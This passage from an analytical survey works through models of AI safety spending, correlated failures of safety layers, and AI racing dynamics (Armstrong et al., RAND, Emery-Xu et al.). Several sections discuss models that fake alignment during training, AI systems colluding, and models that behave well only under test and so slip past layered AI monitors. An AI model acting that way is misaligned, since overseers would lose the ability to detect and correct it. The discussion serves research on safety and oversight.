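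The rule still holds when the firm's spending can't reach a common cause of failure, but the best budget is lower because the 37% applies only to the part of the expected loss that spending can remove. If two thirds of the expected loss comes from such a cause, the firm should spend at most 12% of the total expected loss on its layers.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% is a limit for all reasonable curves. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it isn't. Willemson uses the curve v(1 − z/b)^k, which reaches zero when spending reaches b. As k falls towards 2, the best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss, and a slight change to the curve keeps this result within Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Dropping one smoothness condition lets k fall towards 1, and the best budget can then approach 100%, because the curve is close to a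 straight line. If $99 removes an expected loss of $100 in equal steps, each dollar saves slightly more than a dollar, so the firm should spend all $99. Hausken had found earlier counterexamples, but they departed further from the original model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to using the model, accepts that the rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold.

These exceptions matter for AI safety, where a safeguard may provide most of its value only once it is finished. Gordon and Loeb also assume that new spending has no fixed costs, and they exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to spending against the disasters in this literature. Even for ordinary breaches, it is a share of only the losses the firm counts, so a firm that bears a tenth of the total damage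 and ignores the rest would spend at most 3.7% of the total. The 2016 guide describes an extension that counts losses to others, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts the model to attacks that arrive in bursts.

### When capability raises the stakes

In Gordon and Loeb's model the firm takes the danger as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets a firm choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on defending it. For each unit of AI deployed, a breach costs λθ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ reflects how far the damage from a breach can spread. Spending r per unit leaves a breach probability of 1/(1 + r), so the firm minimises

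λθ/(1 + r) + r

The minimum is where (1 + r)² = λθ, which gives r = √(λθ) − 1. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on this defence. If λθ is 4, it spends 1 per unit and halves the breach probability. If λθ is 9, it spends 2 per unit and cuts the probability by two-thirds. The expected loss that remains is √(λθ) per unit, so it rises from 2 to 3 between these two cases even though the firm spends more on defence.

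This breach curve belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, so the firm spends at most 25% of the undefended loss. It spends that much when λθ is 4, and two ninths of the loss when λθ is 9.

The cost of security can also lead a firm to deploy less AI as the AI becomes more capable. In Choi's model, once λθ exceeds 1, the best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's capability and μ measures how ready the organisation is to use AI. If λ and μ are both 4, deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9.

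That result depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority before their controls have caught up. If controls limited access regardless of capability, the effect would disappear. Better containment also helps by lowering λ. With capability at 4, cutting λ from 4 to 1 raises deployment from 1 to 5. In Choi's model, a firm builds containment over years but buys defence each period, so a developer that looks only at this year's budget may neglect containment, the more valuable of the two.

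### Attackers who choose their route

Multiplying miss rates makes sense when danger arrives at random and each layer either catches it or doesn't, but an intelligent attacker looks for the cheapest way in. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a system as a network of points that an attacker can reach step by step. Money spent defending a step makes it more expensive for the attacker, and the costs along a route add up instead of multiplying. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's return, which is the value of everything taken divided by the cost of taking it.

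If only one target has any value, the best defence is a perimeter. Of the sets of steps that every route to the target must cross, the defender picks the one that is cheapest to defend and spends the whole budget there. The best defence has several layers when points along the way are valuable too.

Suppose a web server is worth 1 to an attacker, and the database behind it is worth 9. The defender could spend the whole budget on the server, which would add 2 to the cost of breaking into it, or on the database, which is easier to defend and would become 18 more expensive to reach from the server. If the defender splits the budget evenly, these costs rise by 1 and 9. The attacker can then pay 1 to gain the server, or 10 to gain both, which are worth 10 together, so the return is 1 either way. If the defender spends everything on the database, the attacker can break into the server for free.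 If the defender spends everything on the server, the attacker pays 2 and gains 10, a return of 5. These numbers reproduce the returns that Barth and colleagues report for their example.

A developer mainly worried about the theft of one trained model is closer to the perimeter case, while one that faces many smaller harms on the way to a major one is closer to the layered case. But minimising the attacker's return is an odd goal when the worst outcome is a disaster, because an attacker may be willing to make a loss.

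Some of the budget can also go to responding after an attack. Barth and colleagues prove that a defender who keeps moving money towards the routes attackers have used does nearly as well, over many rounds, as one with the best fixed plan, provided that no single attack is catastrophic. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let a defender pay for finding flaws before an attack, repairing the damage afterwards, or both. Depending on the costs, the best plan funds neither, one or both. In their simulations, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. Faster repair is therefore worth paying for if the harm grows with time, but it does not help against a disaster that leaves nothing to repair.

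Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach the stronger conclusion that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This follows almost directly from their assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. That assumption may not hold for a developer that can delay an action until someone has checked it, so such a developer still has a reason to pay for detection.

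### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for *alignment*, which means making AI systems behave as people intend, against seven conditions that could defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to be aligned during training, and a world in which judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Their analysis is theoretical, but it suggests that the cheapest techniques have similar weaknesses.

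Three techniques fit easily into the way companies already build models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another trains it on an AI's ratings, and *weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could make all three fail. The second and third are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. A developer that pays for all three may therefore get protection closer to one layer than to three.

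Other pairs look more promising, such as *debate* and *representation engineering*. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think a model that only pretends to be aligned might fool representation engineering, but that debate could expose it. Representation engineering, in turn, is not vulnerable to collusion or to the difficulty of judging answers. Only one of the seven conditions threatens both techniques: a model learns the wrong lesson from its training and behaves differently in new situations.

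The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in the comparison also reduce performance the most. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Companies in a race have the least reason to accept lower performance, so competition may push them towards techniques that fail together.

This comparison is useful for choosing what to research, but it can't be used to set a budget. It records whether a condition threatens a technique, but not how likely the condition is. Two techniques that share five weaknesses might fail together 0.01% of the time or 50%. Some of the judgments are also unsettled. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as prone to neither in their summary table.

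*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports measured miss rates for a narrower problem, automated checks on actions that AI agents propose. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When a set of fixed rules was combined with one AI judge, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

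The second AI judge therefore missed about half of what the first had missed. An independent check that missed half of all dangerous actions would have added as much protection, although it would look poor if tested alone. Yang also found that extra rules cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the combined checks had missed. These figures support Dung and Mai's theoretical argument that a less reliable technique is often the better investment if its failures are less correlated with those of the other techniques.

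Layers that share no component can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose a tenth of dangerous cases are hard, and each judge misses 70% of those but only 3.3% of the easy ones, so that it misses 10% overall. Two judges whose errors are independent on any given case would still both miss 5% of cases, nearly all of them hard, and adding a third judge would lower the figure only to 3.4%. Yang could not determine how much of the measured overlap came from hard cases. Money spent replacing a shared component would do nothing about that part of the overlap.

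A shared component can also link systems that look separate. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, model a large population of AI agents built on the same underlying model. A fault in the underlying model affects all the agents at once, so adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk. Their numbers are illustrative, but the argument applies equally to a developer that uses copies of one model to check each other.

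### Test for common failures before adding layers

The most useful lesson for practitioners is to measure how the existing layers fail together before paying for another. They can do this by running every layer on the same dangerous cases and comparing the share that all of them miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

A test with relatively few cases can reveal a large common cause of failure. If three layers each miss 10% of cases independently, the expected number of joint misses in 200 cases is 0.2. If a common cause makes all three fail together in 2% of cases, the expected number is about four, and the chance of seeing none is only about 1.4%. Confirming that joint misses are rare takes many more cases. A developer would need about 3,000 cases without a joint miss to be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%.

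If the layers miss the same cases, the developer should spend the next dollar on finding out what those cases have in common, or on a layer that works differently. It should judge a new layer by the share of those missed cases the layer catches per dollar, because the existing layers already catch the rest.

Such tests only reveal failures that testers can produce. Yang's cases involved no attacker who adapted to the checks. Yang also found no sign of dependence between the rules and the AI judges, but could not establish that they were independent. A model that behaved well only while under test could defeat several layers at once and leave no joint misses in the data. To guard against this, the developer has to examine what each layer assumes, as Dung and Mai do, and avoid making every layer rely on the same assumption. Even well-chosen layers restrain only the systems of the developer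 that pays for them, so they do little to reduce the risk to everyone if the least careful developer determines it.

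## A race in which skimping on safety wins: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

If being careful takes time, the least careful developer may also be the first to finish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford released it as a report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models extend it directly.

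### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

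A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities are less than 1 apart only 19% of the time, so a team that takes no precautions seldom overtakes a more capable, fully careful one. If µ is 0.1, the team without precautions always overtakes the careful one.

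### When nobody knows anyone's capability

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε.

Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, es. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

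es·ε/µ = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives exactly 1, the lowest value of s at which there is no risk. A third team would lower s to 0.67 and raise the risk to 33%. With five teams, s is 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

Few real developers know this little. Armstrong and colleagues defended the setting by noting that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Their argument was easier to believe in 2013 than it is now, when developers publish test scores for each model they release.

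### What teams do when they know more

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The same balancing gives

s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again capped at 1. Weak teams take more risk because they would seldom have won anyway and so have little to lose by cutting corners. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while one with a capability of 2 chooses complete safety. The stronger team still wins every time, so a disaster becomes likely only when all the teams are weak.

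If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between its capability and the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, the most safety it can have without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With e = 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the runner-up's capability were 0.4 instead, the leader would run no risk.

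Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster, here for e = 1 and µ = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both settings with information, the weaker team is less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* partly supports this, since people who were behind took more risks. But that result comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found no difference. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people who are behind would endanger everyone else.

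### Is ignorance safer?

The most striking claim in *Racing to the Precipice* is that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Bostrom calls this kind of problem an *information hazard*, a harm that comes from spreading true information. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to assume it is average. With more information, some teams learn that they are weak and others that they are nearly tied, and both have reasons to cut corners on safety.

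The abstract omits an exception to this claim that appears in the body of the paper. Having no information about capabilities is never more dangerous than having some, but whether public information is worse than private information depends on enmity (e) and on µ. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if capabilities are public. When µ is 2, public information is worse, with a risk of 23% compared with 19% for private information.

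As µ grows, public information becomes riskier than private information because close races become rare more slowly than races among weak teams. The chance that the runner-up is within a given distance of the leader shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that all n teams fall below a given capability shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With two teams and e = 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 roughly halves the risk under public information, from 23% to 12%, but cuts it to a quarter under private information, from 8% to 2%.

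Some readers took the result as an argument for secrecy. In *A model of AI development*, a forum thread about the report's release, one commenter was glad to have something to cite when people called MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation) too secretive. The model gives little support for this. It concerns information about teams' capabilities, and its safest setting requires teams not to know their own, which no secrecy policy can arrange. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust they want teams to build.

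### Capability, enmity and the number of teams

Less surprisingly, a higher µ lowers the risk in every setting, except where the risk is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk. In the two-team example, cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33% to 19% under private information and from 42% to 23% under public information. "Racing to the Precipice" recommends joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims to reduce enmity.

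*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a more specific way to lower enmity: having developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two teams with e = 1 each pledge half the prize to causes that both consider 60% as good as keeping the money. Winning safely is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, while a rival's safe win is worth 0.3 instead of nothing. The teams behave as if e were 0.625, and with µ = 2 and public information the risk falls from 42% to 28%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, even though the winner gives away half the prize. The weak point is enforcement, because a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

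More teams usually mean more risk. Under public information, extra teams shrink the leader's average margin, which is µ/(n + 1). With µ = 2, it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Under private information, extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. Under public information, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up, since this would help only in unusual conditions and if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

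### Cheaper safety, mistaken beliefs and second chances

In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Miles Brundage questioned this assumption in comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

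Much depends on this assumption. Suppose the score is c − κs, where κ is the speed a team loses per unit of safety. Dividing the score by κ gives the original model with µ/κ in place of µ, so halving κ has the same effect as doubling µ. For five teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20% if teams know nothing, from 67% to 33% under private information and from 67% to 45% under public information. If safety did not slow teams down, every team would choose s = 1.

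A commenter in the release thread made a similar complaint about reputation, arguing that carmakers fit air bags partly because accidents are bad for business, and that a modeller who leaves out such incentives can get whatever result he likes. Another replied that companies and governments can also protect their reputations with cover-ups, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. In the model, a reward for being careful would work much like a lower κ. One reader of Brundage's comments answered that the situations most worth studying are those in which incentives don't already favour safety. That is a fair reason to build the model, but it doesn't show how common those situations are.

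Teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Suppose instead that they all think the risk is half its true size, so that a team with safety s expects its AI to succeed with probability (1 + s)/2. Balancing gain and cost as before, when no team knows any capability, gives

s = µ/(en) − 1

and zero if this is negative. In the example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, safety drops from 1 to 0, and disaster goes from impossible to certain. An underestimate of only 10% produces an 11% risk. Another commenter in the release thread had worried about something like this, a company whose researchers work without safeguards because they trust a separate team to contain the danger.

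Finally, teams choose once and can't respond to one another. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually cutting precautions in response to their rivals, but their equations cover only the end point. A team can't slow down to see whether its rivals will follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that a one-shot race leaves no room for such coordination. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder.

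### Adding luck

In the 2013 race, the team with the higher score wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. For two states with scores k₁ and k₂, they use the contest function

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the winner is decided by a coin toss. At m = 5 a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the 2013 one.

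Luck makes skimping on safety less worthwhile. For two states that know nothing about capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 1, the 2013 formula gives a 50% risk. The risk is 31% with m = 5 and zero with m = 2.

Luck also changes the comparison between private and public information. With e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, states that can see they are close gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival doesn't know it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks. Whatever the value of m, the race is at least as safe when states know no capabilities, not even their own, as it is under private information.

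Even in very decisive races, the extra danger from public information can be small. At these values of e and µ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5% under both private and public information. The gap that Emery-Xu and colleagues report therefore appears when m is high but finite, and closes again as luck stops affecting the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest openness while a technology is young and progress uncertain, and more secrecy near the end of a race. To follow that advice, a government would need to know m. They propose judging it from how confident the participants sound, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and taking more risks. The timing is consistent with a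 rise in decisiveness, but equally with America's entry into the war.

### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

In the 2013 model, a losing team causes no harm, however few precautions it takes. Under public information with e = 1, for example, a runner-up close enough to threaten the leader takes none. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's.

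Two states that know neither their own nor each other's capabilities each choose s = γ when e = 1, µ = 2 and luck plays no part. The risk is zero if only the winner's precautions matter and 50% if both states' precautions count equally. If both count, a winning state's safety depends partly on its rival's precautions, so each state benefits less from its own and takes fewer. When states know their own capabilities, another problem is that the loser is usually the weaker state, which tends to be less careful.

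The size of this effect depends on the assumption that overall safety is an average. Suppose instead that both states launch their AIs and either one can cause a disaster independently, so that overall safety is the product of the two levels. A state then can't rely on its rival's precautions, because its own AI is dangerous whatever the rival does. With µ = 1.5 and the other values unchanged, the risk is 25% if only the winner matters, 44% with two independent dangers and 62.5% with the equally weighted average. Both alternatives imply that the 2013 model understates the risk if losing projects are dangerous too, but by very different amounts.

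Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases. In the race for long-range missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as an example of the danger of private information, because a state that wrongly thought it was behind took more risk. The case shows how a mistaken belief can speed up a race. But the model concerns precautions against accidents, and the case includes no evidence that the United States became less careful about those as it built more missiles.

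## Two countries choosing whether to accelerate: the RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces a contest between two governments, like the missile race, to a single choice. Each country either keeps to a baseline AGI programme or accelerates by moving resources away from risk mitigation. The researchers have the United States and China in mind, and they assume that exactly one country will build AGI.

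### One table, two games

The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, its gain from adopting AGI later. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country's chance falls to x. Whenever either country accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control or war.

With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are:

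| Own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B = 70 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 58 − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 82 − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 70 − c |

Suppose the rival keeps to baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50% to 70%, and arriving first is worth 60 more than arriving second, so the country gains 12 and pays c. In general, accelerating against a restrained rival pays if

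(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is 5, each country gets 70 when both hold back and 65 when both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 77 and its rival gets 53. Whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and get 65 rather than 70. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had cooperated.

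If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 62, less than it would get if both held back, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 50 by accelerating and 38 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this a *coordination game*. Others call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

The report's title names only the first of these two results. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c, so we can't tell from their model which game the two countries are playing.

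In the coordination game, a country's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. Holding back gains c − 12 if the rival does the same and loses 12 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back is above 12/c. A country needs to be more than 60% confident if c is 20, but only more than 10% confident if c is 120.

Both countries also have to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that they assess it identically. If one instead puts c at 20 and the other at 5, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does best to accelerate too.

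### Choosing again each round

In a second version of the model, the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, and earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. The chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round is p. If each country commits to one choice for the whole game, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is a country's return per round when both hold back, and F is its return per round if it accelerates alone. With c = 5 and p = 0.9, C has to exceed F by about 0.8. That condition is hard to meet if faster development also brings products to market sooner.

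Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Suppose each holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates permanently (a *grim trigger* strategy). If we ignore the interim returns, a country that accelerates first has an edge for only one round. AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round, so the edge is worth 1.2 instead of 12. But both countries will lose c whenever AGI arrives, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 1.2.

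This depends on quick detection. c has to exceed 4.9 if the rival takes five rounds to notice the cheating, and 7.8 if it takes ten. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, since a threat to retaliate doesn't deter cheating that nobody can detect.

### What if the careful country arrives first?

In the RAND table, both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the baseline country builds AGI first. A country that holds back against an accelerating rival therefore gives up 12 without lowering the risk. Because c is the same in both cells of the right-hand column, it cancels out when the country compares them, and mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is.

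That assumption is reasonable if acceleration itself does harm, for instance by provoking a war, or if the loser releases its rushed system anyway. It fits less well with Abraham and colleagues' own description of the baseline strategy as producing a lower-risk AGI.

Suppose instead that the countries pay c only if an accelerating country arrives first. The payoffs become:

| Own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
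|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 58 − 0.7c |
| Accelerated | 82 − 0.7c | 70 − c |

Mutual restraint is now stable when 70 > 82 − 0.7c, or when c is above about 17. The threshold is higher than 12 because a country that accelerates alone still loses the race 30% of the time, in which case it does no damage.

The bigger change is in the right-hand column. If the rival accelerates, holding back is better when 58 − 0.7c is more than 70 − c, that is, when c is above 40. Each country then does best to hold back whatever the other does, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. In the RAND version this can happen only if x is above 0.5, meaning that caution makes a country *more* likely to arrive first.

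The two thresholds are (0.5 − x)(A − B)/(1 − x) and (0.5 − x)(A − B)/x. The second is very sensitive to x:

| Baseline country's chance against an accelerating rival (x) | Mutual restraint stable, RAND version | Mutual restraint stable, revised version | Restraint best whatever the rival does, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | c above 24 | c above 27 | c above 240 |
| 0.2 | c above 18 | c above 22.5 | c above 90 |
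| 0.3 | c above 12 | c above 17 | c above 40 |
| 0.4 | c above 6 | c above 10 | c above 15 |

A careful country that could still win has good reason to stay careful. A country with little chance of winning gains almost no safety by holding back, so it would do so alone only if the expected harm from racing were enormous.

Abraham and colleagues mention another variation, in which two accelerated programmes are more dangerous than one. A country then lowers the risk by holding back, even if its rival accelerates. With the same numbers, and with both countries again bearing c whoever wins, holding back is the better choice if the second accelerated programme would add more than 12 to the expected cost.

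### Could self-interest favour a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that only the winner's precautions count. It concludes that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain.

In the RAND model, each of two states either races or pauses. The winner causes a disaster with probability 15% if it raced and never if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, and both states lose C in a disaster. The model uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest function, with 1/σ in place of the decisiveness m, so luck matters more when σ is higher. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, dropping precautions directly makes a state faster. With equal capabilities and σ = 0.1, a pausing state beats a racing one 18% of the time.

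Their formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| Assumptions | Mutual pause stable | Pausing best even against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, racing gains twice as much speed | C above 2.2 | C above 53 |

The first three rows use parameter values that Roussel and colleagues chose. The last row keeps the 15% risk but doubles the speed that a country gains by taking it. This barely affects whether a mutual pause is stable, but it makes the cost needed to justify pausing alone six times as large. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The speed a country gains by dropping its precautions matters more here,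 and those researchers weren't estimating it.

When the two states have unequal capabilities, one may pause while the other races. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both pause. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The other state races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

"Moratorium" is a misleading name for a pause in this model, because a state that pauses still goes on to build superintelligence safely, and may do so before a racing rival. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build it. The results therefore support slow, careful development better than they support a ban. If a pausing state had no chance against a racing one, its pause wouldn't lower the risk, C would cancel just as c does in the RAND table, and racing would always be the best reply to racing.

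Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see a disaster as costly. They cite opinion polls, open letters by researchers and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These sources are decent evidence that concern has grown, but they can't show whether governments put C closer to 1 or to 10.

### The case for the dilemma

People who think the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma mostly accept this algebra. They argue that the prize is huge, that a careful country would have little chance of winning, and that neither country would detect the other's cheating in time.

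An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes two people who hold this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any government alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. Each side would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using and can retaliate with if attacked. On the view Ash is answering, building AGI is the same as using it. A country that had kept to a treaty would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

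*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice that a country might still influence. Once the rival is racing, a disaster that would hit both countries equally cancels out of the decision, however large it is. A worse disaster therefore doesn't slow the race, but it does widen the range of conditions in which countries deploy AGI at an expected loss.

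Governments may also fear defeat as much as disaster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, show in *The Manhattan Trap* how tolerating such a risk could be rational. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States regards these two outcomes as equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

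Catalini and colleagues express the fear of defeat as a formula, in which a country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Slowing down always reduces security on this measure because the formula leaves out disaster, so it assumes the race instead of explaining it. The formula also doesn't always produce a dilemma, because if ψ is below 1, both countries are more secure by this measure when both race than when both slow down.

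### The replies

Katzke and Futerman accept the pro-racing assumption that superintelligence could defeat a superpower, but argue that it undermines the case for racing because it raises the expected harm from racing as well as the gain from winning. If a controlled system could defeat a superpower, so could one that had escaped control, and a rival that saw such a system coming might attack before it was finished.

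They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. The printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice even against a racing rival and so contradict the text. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that the other will, so monitoring could be far from perfect and still be enough. The 11% comes from invented payoffs, though, and the threshold in the RAND table with c = 20 is 60%. In their example of the United States and China, the United States would do better to hold back if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

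Whether a superintelligence project could be detected is harder to settle. Katzke and Futerman expect that such a project would need data centres too large to hide, but they concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that.

The August 2026 essay answers Ash with a model in which the payoff is zero if neither country builds superintelligence, which makes it closer to a true moratorium than Roussel and colleagues' version. Winning with a controlled system is worth V, losing to one costs V, and a disaster costs D. If the chance of disaster is q, a country that builds alone expects (1 − q)V − qD. This is negative, and mutual restraint is stable, when

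q > V/(V + D)

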